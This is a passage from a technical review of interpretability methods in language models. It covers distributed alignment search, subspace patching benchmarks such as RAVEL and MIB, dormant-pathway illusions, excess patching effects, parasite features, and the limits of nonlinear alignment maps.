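| Principal components, 8 dimensions | 65 | 22% |
| Random subspace, 8 dimensions | 75 | −3% |

The original model got 34 right, so the gain was 40 answers. Patching the think subspace removed 30 of them, and patching its first direction removed 9. The percentages are rough, since resampling the two unpatched models changed their totals by 3 or 4 answers. If we treat the answers as independent, the difference between the two patched totals, 44 and 65, is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real. Zhu and colleagues fixed the number of dimensions and the layers before they saw any competition results, so they could not have picked the most favourable setting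 afterwards.

Patching the eight principal components removed no more of the gain than patching one well-chosen direction, so having eight dimensions isn't enough by itself. The other seven directions of the think subspace clearly matter, but Zhu and colleagues didn't patch those seven alone. We therefore can't tell whether they would remove most of the gain on their own or only in combination with the first.

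The reverse patch, from the trained model into the original one, raised correct answers from 34 to 54, which is half of the gain from training. Doubling the subspace to 16 dimensions raised the share to 60%. So the subspace holds a large part of what training changed, but not all of it.

Patching individual attention heads gave clearer evidence that separate effects don't sum to the total effect. Zhu and colleagues copied one head's output at a time from the trained model into the original and measured how far this shifted the original's activations towards thinking mode. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one head alone produced 44% of the shift caused by training, but the separate effects of all the heads they patched summed to 2.5 times the full shift. In a smaller 1.7-billion-parameter model, one head alone produced 54% of the full shift, but the sum was −0.4 times the full shift.

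### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A subspace can also be too large. Patching the whole state includes every relevant dimension, but it also copies everything else at that site. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests for both problems using facts about cities.

Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is on the continent of", the source prompt is about Tokyo, and we want to patch only the continent. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". If the base prompt asks for Paris's country instead, the same patch should leave the answer as "France". In Mueller and colleagues' version of this test, half of the base prompts ask about the patched attribute and half about another, so a patch that does nothing gets about half of the cases right, as does one that changes every attribute.

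Each source prompt either concerns a different attribute from the base prompt or is a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the city. Copying the source's upcoming answer therefore doesn't help, so this test is stricter than one in which every patch should flip a label.

RAVEL is one of the tasks in the causal variable track of the MIB benchmark. The track compares methods for finding the part of an activation that holds a given variable. Besides DAS and whole-state patching, it tests masks that select from plain coordinates, principal components or SAE latents. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

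| Task and variable | DAS | Plain coordinates | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object colours: answer's position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Object colours: answer's letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| School science: answer's position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| School science: answer's letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
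| Addition: carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| RAVEL: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| RAVEL: language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

The first four rows come from multiple-choice questions. For the answer's letter, patching the whole state works perfectly at the best layer, so a subspace adds nothing. A subspace helps much more with the answer's position, which the patch has to transfer without also transferring the letter. On RAVEL, patching the whole state scores close to the 50% that an unselective patch should get.

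The mask over SAE latents could include any number of them, yet it scored below DAS and the plain coordinates in every row. Selecting several latents together is therefore not enough to match a trained subspace. But the benchmark doesn't vary the number of dimensions within one method, so we can't tell from it how much of DAS's lead comes from using many directions.

The track also includes IOI in GPT-2 small. The task is to separate the position of the repeated name from its identity in the outputs of four attention heads, and the score is the squared error in predicting the logit difference. DAS had errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for the best assignment of whole heads. The heads already separate the two variables to some extent.

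*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used the same benchmark. Only one team entered this track, with two extensions of DAS. One adds a nonlinear function (tanh) and the other a small neural network. On RAVEL in Llama 3.1 8B, the tanh version raised the average score from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. The neural network did no better. On the carry in addition, the tanh version scored 53, against 54 for ordinary DAS. The RAVEL gains might mean that a flat subspace is too simple to capture these attributes, but Arad and colleagues caution that nonlinear methods can find variables the model doesn't have.

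### Where one direction is enough

One direction can be enough to capture a property that is either present or absent, or that varies along a line. Bhalla and colleagues describe temperature, age and formality as lines in Llama 3.1 8B, although the actual activations may curve somewhat.

A single direction can also switch on a general kind of behaviour. Dalili and Mahdavi added one vector from a month group to Mistral 7B's state on prompts where month names were unlikely. This raised the total probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%, while random vectors of the same length barely changed it. The measure counts any month as a success, and selecting a particular month would require moving around the ring.

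Zhu and colleagues found something similar with thinking. Adding the average difference between the two modes at a single layer of the original model raised its accuracy from 0.19 to 0.60, but the same kind of direction removed only 22% of the gain in the patching experiment. When the difference was added at half strength, the model used words like "wait" and "hmm" about as often as the trained model did, but its accuracy was only 0.29, compared with the trained model's 0.43. One direction can reproduce the style of a behaviour without transferring the specific changes that training made.

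A subspace is also harder to interpret than a single latent. A latent gives one number per token, which a short label may describe. A subspace gives several numbers, and its axes can be rotated freely, so interpreting it requires working out what its different regions mean. One SASA group in GPT-2 small responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. The label "words about time" would describe when the group is active, but not how it separates those four categories.

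Dalili and Mahdavi measured this drawback by having a language model describe each unit and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were 83.2% accurate for groups and 86.3% to 88.4% accurate for three types of ordinary SAE. Replacing GPT-2's activations with SASA's reconstructions also preserved 98.7% of its performance at predicting text, compared with at least 99.6% for the ordinary SAEs.

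The groups held more detail than ordinary SAE latents. Dalili and Mahdavi chose the units that best detected a family of words, such as weekdays, and trained a linear classifier to identify which member was present from those units' values. With a single six-dimensional group, the classifier was 86.2% accurate, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary SAE with up to six latents. The best ordinary SAE was also about twice as prone to absorption, in which the main latents for a family activate weakly or not at all while other latents represent one of its members, so patching a "weekday" latent would miss those cases.

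Groups can keep more dimensions than a feature needs. In artificial data with known features, groups matched to one-dimensional features had an effective size of 7.1 dimensions. A penalty on extra dimensions reduced this only to 4.2, so patching such a group would probably copy other information along with the feature.

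## When a patched subspace does more than the network does

Patching a subspace can change the output as a hypothesis predicts even if the network does not normally use that subspace to produce the output. Later layers may respond to the patched state in a way they never do on ordinary inputs.

### A dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) describes how this can happen with a single direction. Patching along a direction changes the output only if the two inputs differ along it and the output depends on it. A direction can meet both conditions by combining a disconnected direction, which varies between inputs but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant one, which can affect the output but has nearly the same value on every input. Patching either one alone does almost nothing. When the patch is along their sum, the inputs' difference in the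 disconnected direction determines how far the state moves, and this movement also changes the dormant part, which affects the output.

Their toy network turns a number x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so its output is x. The first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the patch doesn't change the third coordinate, which is the only one that carries x to the output on ordinary inputs.

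Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, aiming to make the model prefer the repeated name. They used DAS to train a direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP at the last token. The MLP's 3,072 hidden neurons write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so its output matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes to the hidden activation within that space don't affect the MLP's output. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream after the same layer.

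| Patched part | Fall in logit difference | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: trained direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: trained direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

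A fall of 100% means that the two names are equally likely, and a larger fall means that the repeated name is more likely. Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident of the right name, so the 46.7% fall can't be something this MLP normally contributes. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output also eliminated most of the effect. In the equivalent test on the residual-stream direction, removing the part that the name-copying heads don't read left most of the effect intact.

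Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. Suppose an early component writes a direction that a much later one reads. Every MLP layer in between receives that information, so some direction in its hidden neurons varies with it, even if the MLP plays no role in the task. Because there are more hidden neurons than residual-stream dimensions, another direction in the hidden neurons will write to the direction that the later component reads. Patching along a combination of these two hidden directions has the intended effect. In GPT-2 small, they found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

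They also tested factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along trained directions in the MLPs could change the recalled fact, but patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They prove that a small edit to the MLP's weights can reproduce the effect of each such directional patch. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

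They advise patching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on at that token goes through it. They also recommend checking more than the change in output. For their residual-stream direction, they confirmed that the heads known to pass on the name's position write to it. Huang and Hahn followed the advice to patch in the residual stream. They argue that their method offers further protection because it chooses subspaces that depend little on each other, so values from different inputs should combine without producing an unnatural state.

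### The reply

The two sides of this debate overlap. Atticus Geiger, who led the original work on DAS, co-wrote both the published version of Makelov and colleagues' paper and the reply to its 2023 preprint. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and criticise both the test and the experiments.

Their first example is the toy network, where Makelov and colleagues regard (0, 0, 1) as an obviously good direction because the third coordinate carries the signal. But this direction also overlaps with the null space. Removing the overlap leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the good direction is an illusion too.

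That result depends on not rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the length of 1 that the patch formula requires. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but in this example it removes the loss, and the output is 5. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0) gives the same result: after its null-space part is removed, it keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling. The test can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network under either convention, because the output depends on only one direction, and removing the null-space part turns every candidate into that direction. In GPT-2's MLP, the output depends on up to 768 dimensions, so the test is more informative there.

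More broadly, Wu and colleagues argue that the states inputs produce cover only part of the activation space, and that there is no reason for that part to be perpendicular to the null space of the next layer. A faithful direction will therefore often overlap with the null space. They agree that the MLP pattern will be common, but they see it as an ordinary fact about representations.

They also doubt that the MLP direction in GPT-2 is a convincing example. Patching it reversed only 4.2% of predictions, although the model solves 91.6% of the prompts, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They warn that the percentage fall in logit difference can exaggerate small changes. For instance, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. The warning is fair, but the example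 is extreme. The average logit difference in the experiment was about 3.3, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.5 logits, which is large for a component that normally contributes nothing.

Their objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This can only support the hypothesis "return the source's answer", and many directions could do that. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about a version of DAS trained on many examples and tested on new ones.

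Wu and colleagues then repeated the IOI experiment and got nearly the same results, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also found that no single head in layer 8 gave an IIA above zero, whereas the attention output as a whole reached about 48%.

The two sides mostly agree on the measurements, but they disagree about whether a patch should count as explaining a network if it works through a route that ordinary inputs don't use. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That may be reasonable for studying what the network could do. But the purpose of the IOI experiment was to find where GPT-2 holds the name's position, and the MLP direction is misleading about that.

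### Why a part can exceed the whole

The residual-stream direction passed Makelov and colleagues' tests, but patching it had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) investigate how patching a subspace can have a larger effect than patching the full space that contains it in *Whose Effect Is It?*.

Let Δ be the source's state minus the base's, and let w be the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate of the state. A small enough change v moves the output by about w·v. This first-order approximation treats the output as a linear function of the state. If we split Δ into perpendicular parts, their effects sum to w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one part can therefore move the output more than patching the whole state only if the other parts together move it in the opposite direction.

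Their two-dimensional example uses Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. The single direction that increases the output most when patched lies halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5 degrees to Δ. Patching along it adds (0.854, 0.354) to the state and changes the output by 1.207. The rest of Δ is (0.146, −0.354), which changes the output by −0.207.

The inputs don't differ in the second coordinate. Patching along the best direction moves the state by 0.354 in that coordinate. The rest of Δ moves it back, but the network has no second mechanism that opposes the first.

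Now let w be (0, 1), so the output depends only on the second coordinate. Patching the whole state then has no effect, but patching along the 45-degree direction adds (0.5, 0.5) and changes the output by 0.5. This is the dormant pathway again, where the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

For a single pair of inputs, the largest first-order effect of any direction is

½ (w·Δ + |w| |Δ|)

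where |w| and |Δ| are the lengths of the vectors. It equals the whole-state effect w·Δ only if w and Δ point the same way. If θ is the angle between them and is less than 90 degrees, the best direction exceeds the whole state by a factor of ½ (1 + 1/cos θ). At 45 degrees this is the 1.207 of the example, and at 80 degrees it is about 3.4.

Comparing the effect of patching a subspace with the effect of patching the whole state won't detect every dormant pathway. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, patching the illusory direction moved the output from 1 to 5, just as patching the whole state did.

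### What the training objective selects

Whether DAS finds a direction with an excess depends on its loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, keeps falling as the predicted output becomes more probable, even after the patch has moved the output further than the source input would. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared it with a squared error that is lowest when the patch has exactly the same effect as switching the whole input. They call the effect of that switch the total effect and measure it as a change in log odds (the difference between two logits).

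They made the comparison at the last state, the output of the final layer at the last token. Only a rescaling step and the conversion to logits follow it, so patching the whole state must give exactly the total effect. The experiment covered 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and tasks such as subject–verb agreement, sentiment, RAVEL and IOI. They treated each task in each model as a case and kept the 1,168 cases with enough test data and a clearly positive total effect. For each case, they trained single directions with both losses from the same three starting points.

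With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. With squared error, its median distance from the total effect was 3.0%. Since the starting points were the same, this is strong evidence that the loss causes most of the excess.

How large the excess can be depends on the angle between the gradient and the average change of the state. In tasks with only two possible answers, this angle had a median of 79.7 degrees, so most of the difference between the two inputs' last states is perpendicular to the direction that decides the answer. The angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest possible effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model.

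One alternative explanation is that the inputs also differ in a second feature that works against the first. Patching the whole state would transfer both features, so patching only the first would rightly have a larger effect. In the original agreement tasks, for example, the subject's noun changed along with its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these tasks so that only the number changed, and the effect of DAS patching still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases.

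Testing on new data didn't remove the excess either. On RAVEL's test prompts, DAS exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where a single direction could. Using more directions can make the problem worse. In a version of IOI with 20 names, no single direction exceeded the total effect, but DAS did in every model once it had 16 or more dimensions.

This excess effect has also influenced published rankings. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, gave DAS a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching. An error in its released code swapped token positions and affected 19 of the tasks. On the other ten, DAS still beat whole-state patching in all 90 published comparisons, while the methods that don't train on the patch's effect did so in only 76 of 600.

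### The role of attention

Patching one position before the last state doesn't replace everything the output depends on, so its effect has to be measured. In six models of up to about 1 billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched one region of a sentence at a time, such as the subject, at every second layer, and they call each combination of region and layer a cell. Of the 18,221 cells that the change in the input could reach, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489. The median excess at those cells was 0.14 times the total effect.

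Much of this excess comes from changes in attention. A head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. The conversion is exponential, so a token with a weight of 1% reaches about 50% if its score rises by 4.6 and the other scores stay the same. Patching the whole state may leave the score almost unchanged, because the inputs differ mainly in ways that don't affect it. But a trained direction can combine a component that differs between the inputs with one that affects the score. The patch then raises the score, and the last token receives information from a position that would otherwise have little weight.

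To measure this, they froze attention by running the patched model with the attention weights from the unpatched base run. Freezing removed 58% of the total excess across all cells. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect with attention frozen, so freezing doesn't simply disable the model.

Aiming the squared error at the total effect works poorly inside the network, because a single cell usually produces only part of that effect. DAS trained this way exceeded whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 times the total effect, nearly as much as with cross-entropy. Aiming the loss at the cell's own whole-state effect instead kept the result close to that effect. A difference of class means, which isn't trained on the output, also stayed close on the tasks where the comparison was possible.

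### The route test

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a test for deciding how much of a trained direction's effect the network itself produces at a cell:

1. Patch the direction at the cell and measure its effect on the test pairs.
2. Patch the cell's whole state, first alone and then together with each other region of the same layer. For each combination, subtract the effect of patching the other region alone. Use the training pairs to choose the setting in which the cell adds most.
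3. Measure the cell's whole-state effect in that setting on the test pairs.
4. Patch the direction again with attention frozen.
5. Compute confidence intervals by resampling the test pairs.
6. If the whole-state effect is clearly above zero, report the ratio of the direction's effect to it. A ratio clearly above 1 means an excess.
7. If the whole-state effect isn't clearly above zero, check whether the direction's effect is clearly above both zero and the whole-state effect. If it is, the cell is "off-route": the direction can change the output there, but there's no sign that the network normally does so. If it isn't, the test gives no evidence that the network uses the cell.

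The second step is included because a cell may matter only in combination with another. For example, if two words both express a sentiment, patching only one makes them conflict.

These results come from Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first four rows use the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the last uses a sentence ending in "I felt very". All effects are expressed as multiples of the total effect.

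| Patched state | Trained direction | Whole state, best setting | Trained direction, attention frozen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Below the whole state |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 | About equal |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Excess, mostly through attention |
| Last state | 2.98 | 1.00 | 2.98 | Excess, not through attention |
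| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | About 0 | 0.43 | Off-route, little through attention |

The whole-state effects suggest that the network has already moved most of the information elsewhere by layer 10. A map of DAS effects alone would make "cherished" at that layer look like the most important of the three cells in the review's text.

Across the six models, 4,300 cells were off-route. The median effect in these cells was 0.04 times the total effect, but one in ten had an effect above 0.43 times the total.

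The route test covers at most one other region at a time and patches only the last token of each region, so it can miss effects that need three regions together or that travel through earlier tokens. The measurements inside the network used single directions, and all the models were base models without instruction tuning. The first-order theory is much less accurate inside the network than at the last state. At 4,894 cells, at least one trained direction exceeded the maximum the theory predicts, mostly through attention. The route test doesn't depend on the theory, because it compares measured effects.

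Whole-state patching is also a suitable reference only when the hypothesis predicts the source's own answer. In the earlier addition example, patching the whole state transfers the source's own answer, so a subspace that held the carry perfectly would produce the predicted 32 far more often. That difference wouldn't be a sign of inflation. The same applies to RAVEL's standard scoring, which requires a patch to leave other attributes unchanged. A direction that passes the route test may still not represent the hypothesized variable, since the test measures only the size of the direction's effect.

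### When an unnatural state matters

A patch can move the state outside its normal range without doing any harm. Grant and colleagues call a patched state divergent if the network doesn't produce it on ordinary inputs of the intended class. They show that divergence is hard to avoid. Copying one coordinate moved the days of the week off their circle, and for almost any other shape that natural states form, copying a coordinate between some pair of them also produces a state off the shape. They also found that patched states were farther than normal from natural states under three common methods: patching with mean differences, replacing states with SAE reconstructions, and Boundless DAS.

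Divergence is harmless to many claims if it lies in directions that don't affect later computation, or if later layers depend only on a value's sign and the patch preserves it. But a change that cancels out by the end of the network may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

Their example of harmful divergence is a network that labels a state "A" if the sum of three hidden units is positive:

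- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Units u₁ and u₂ detect class A, and u₃ is zero for all four natural states. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which u₁ and u₂ are zero and u₃ is 0.5. The label changes to "A" as intended, but only because u₃ is active.

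Such a patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third possible label, C, and a context input to the network. A context value of 0.8 isn't enough to produce C from natural states, but it is enough from the patched state, because the third unit has already contributed part of what is needed to produce C. An experimenter who tested only lower context values would miss this effect, and testing every context in a real model isn't feasible.

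To reduce divergence, they added a term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. They tested it on Wu and colleagues' price-range experiment with Boundless DAS, where a small weight on the term brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. In a small artificial task, directions trained on a version of this term alone also transferred better to classes left out of training. They acknowledge that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

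The distance a patch moves the state is an imperfect warning on its own. A subspace patch never changes the state by more than the full difference between the two inputs' states, so the change can be modest even when the patch acts through a route the network doesn't normally use.

### DAS and whole-state patching on grammar

A trained direction can also overfit the training sentences. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, compared single-direction DAS with whole-state patching in Pythia 1B. One of their topics was sentences in which a word such as "who" stands for an object missing later in the sentence. For example, "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete, but "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object such as "her". They asked whether the model handles seven such constructions with the same components.

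They trained DAS on all but one construction and tested it on the one left out. One test set used the training vocabulary, and the other used entirely different words and a new sentence template. Whole-state patching gave a similar pattern of effects on both sets, but the DAS results didn't carry over to the new words and template. On the combined output of the attention heads, DAS had smaller effects than whole-state patching even with the training vocabulary, especially in the early and middle layers. Relying on DAS for that output would have made later layers look relatively more important. The two methods agreed more closely on individual heads.

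The comparison isn't entirely equal, because the DAS direction had to transfer from other constructions and whole-state patching doesn't require that. But DAS had to transfer on both test sets, so this difference can't explain the failure on the new sentences by itself. Each construction supplied only 200 training examples (400 after swapping base and source), and DAS might do better with more varied data.

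This failure differs from the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured. Testing on new sentences can reveal a direction that depends on the training vocabulary, but it won't necessarily reveal one that pushes the output too far on every sentence. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, the excess often disappeared when the test sentences used a different construction or template, but it almost always remained on RAVEL's new prompts.

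In all seven constructions, the same few middle-layer attention heads had the largest effects of any heads. Kumon and Yanaka also checked the whole-state results without patching, by amplifying the outputs of three of these heads. This improved the model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones on a separate benchmark, in most categories that involved such missing phrases and where its score wasn't already near the maximum.

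## When a subspace fits a false hypothesis

DAS trains a subspace until patching it produces the outputs that a hypothesis predicts. This training can succeed even when the hypothesis is false, so success does not show that the model contains the hypothesised variable. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a patch that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

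### Joining two unrelated directions

"The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both continue with "is", so the subject's gender doesn't affect the verb. A competent model still needs to represent gender for other purposes, such as choosing between "he" and "she". We can therefore expect one direction in its activations to separate masculine from feminine subjects, and another to shift the verb between singular and plural when an experimenter changes the activations along it. Sutter and colleagues call the first a discriminative direction and the second a steering direction. A parasite feature combines the two, so that the model appears to use gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

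Ordinary patching along a direction v measures the difference between source and base along v and adds it back along the same v. If the alignment map can be any invertible matrix, the two directions can differ:

h′ = h_b + (r·(h_s − h_b)) w

The patch reads from direction r and writes to direction w. The only restriction is that r·w = 1.

Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and does not affect the verb. The second determines the verb, which is plural if this coordinate is above 0. All our subjects are singular, with a second coordinate of −2. Let the patch read along r = (1, 0) and write along w = (1, 2).

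- With a feminine source and a masculine base, the difference along r is 2, so the patch adds (2, 4). The state moves from (−1, −2) to (1, 2), and the verb becomes "are".
- With the roles reversed, the state moves from (1, −2) to (−1, −6), and the verb stays "is".
- With two subjects of the same gender, the difference is 0 and nothing changes.

Ordinary one-direction patching can't do this here. Patching along the best direction, halfway between the axes, raises the second coordinate only to −1. Copying both coordinates fails too, because the feminine source is also singular.

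The dormant pathway is a special case of this, in which the first direction has no effect on any output and the second barely varies on ordinary inputs. A parasite feature requires neither condition. The network can regularly use the gender direction for pronouns, and the verb direction varies whenever subjects differ in number. The patched state may therefore be one the network often produces for other sentences, so a check for unnatural states could miss it.

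### When such a map exists

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature under three conditions:

1. There is a steering direction. Moving the state far enough one way along it always gives one output, and moving it far enough the other way always gives the other.
2. There is a discriminative direction, along which the two classes of input lie on opposite sides of a gap.
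3. States of the same class lie close together compared with that gap. The two directions also must not be parallel.

The third condition is needed because the map multiplies every difference along the discriminative direction by the same factor. Suppose the gender coordinate lies between 0.9 and 1.1 from zero on either side, and the verb is reliably plural above 0.5 and reliably singular below −0.5 on the second coordinate. Subjects of different gender differ by at least 1.8, and the patch has to move the second coordinate by at least 2.5, from −2 to 0.5, so the factor must exceed 2.5 / 1.8, or about 1.4. Subjects of the same gender differ by up to 0.2, and patching between them must move the second coordinate by less than 1.5, the distance from −2 to −0.5, so the factor must also be below 7.5, and any value between these limits works.

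Ordinary DAS uses rotations, which can't amplify a difference. A second theorem covers rotations, but under stricter conditions. In the example, each gender would have to lie more than 2.5 from the middle, instead of 0.9. Ordinary DAS is therefore less prone to parasite features, though it can still find them.

The first proof also depends on the unpatched network already giving the algorithm's answers, which is not one of the three conditions. The proof shows that a patch between two inputs of the same class leaves the output unchanged, and this output matches the algorithm's only if it did so before the patch. That holds for addition but not for the gender rule, under which every feminine subject should take "are". In the gender experiment, the training target for same-gender pairs was no change in the output.

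The definition has a weakness too, since it requires the two directions to be "causally independent", which Sutter and colleagues admit is hard to define inside a neural network. They suggest that the directions could count as independent if the two properties are unrelated in the training data, or if moving along one direction doesn't affect the threshold on the other.

### Gender and verb number

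The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole state, then applies an invertible linear transformation to the first two coordinates. The experiments patch the first of the two resulting coordinates, so the patch can read along one direction in a learned plane and write along another in the same plane.

For the gender rule, Sutter and colleagues trained this map in Pythia 1B on 400 sentence pairs and tested it on 50 new pairs, patching at the last token of the subject. The map had strong effects across many layers, stronger than those of a one-dimensional rotation trained the same way.

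They repeated the experiment in two other models. The score is the average change in log odds, converted here to a factor. In Qwen2-1.5B, the flexible map multiplied the odds of the target verb form over the other form by about 17 at its best layer, compared with about 8 for the rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the two maps did about equally well, with factors of 12 and 13. So in at least one model, ordinary DAS with a single direction was enough to make gender influence verb number. The score doesn't measure how often the target form became the more probable one.

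This parasite feature is harmless because nobody would seriously propose that a model uses this rule, but such features become a problem when the hypothesis is plausible.

### Carrying the one

Llama 3.1 8B could plausibly use a carry variable to add two-digit numbers, but ordinary DAS had found only faint signs of one. With the more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found a patch that changed the tens digit as the hypothesis predicts, and it worked best at layer 20. On its own, this result would suggest that the model has a carry variable that a rotation was too simple to find.

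They used two diagnostics to check. The first was a sweep of the learned plane. They chose points spread evenly over it, moved the state of a randomly chosen test prompt to each point, and recorded how far the answer changed. If the plane held the carry, moving a sum without a carry to where the sums with a carry lie should raise its answer by 10. Instead, both groups lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The groups were separated along one diagonal, but it was moving along the other diagonal that raised or lowered the answer by 10. The plane for the gender rule looked the same. So ordinary subspace patching of the plane, which copies both coordinates from source to base, should do very little.

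As a control, they trained the same kind of map on a variable that models do use, the number of the subject in ordinary subject–verb agreement. Singular and plural prompts lay inside the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, so the direction that separated the inputs could also change the output. This is only one faithful case, but it shows that a map of this kind can pass the sweep.

The second diagnostic is ablation. Sutter and colleagues removed the plane from the residual stream at layer 20. The model's accuracy on two-digit addition was then 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model. If the model depended on the plane for the carry, it should have failed on many of the sums that need a carry. Removing random planes gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, plus or minus 0.13 over ten trials. Accuracy was slightly lower when the learned plane was removed, so the model may make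 some use of that plane.

Sutter and colleagues add that models can compensate for ablated components, so a small drop in accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the plane is unused. The diagnostic also requires a task that the model can already do, so it can't be used on the gender rule.

A further experiment, which seems to me the most convincing, kept the carry as the input property but trained the map to change the answer by some other amount, from 1 to 9. Every amount worked, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition adds 7 when it carries the one, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model adds 10 by this route.

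Llama could still have a carry variable elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A nonlinear map might find such a variable, but it could also find much more. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. This holds even when the patches use only values that real inputs produce. The proof makes five assumptions:

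1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs give different states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
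5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, but they argue that language models can usually produce every output in practice.

The sum 17 + 25, with a carry of 0 patched in from 30 + 47, shows why the theorem holds. Every input has its own state, so a flexible enough map can convert the state for 17 + 25 into a code with two parts, "carry 1" and "this was 17 + 25". The patch changes the first part to "carry 0". No real input has the resulting code, so the map can convert it back into any unused state, including one that makes the network output 32. The map therefore computes the carry and determines the answer. The network only needs to keep its inputs distinct and be able to output 32.

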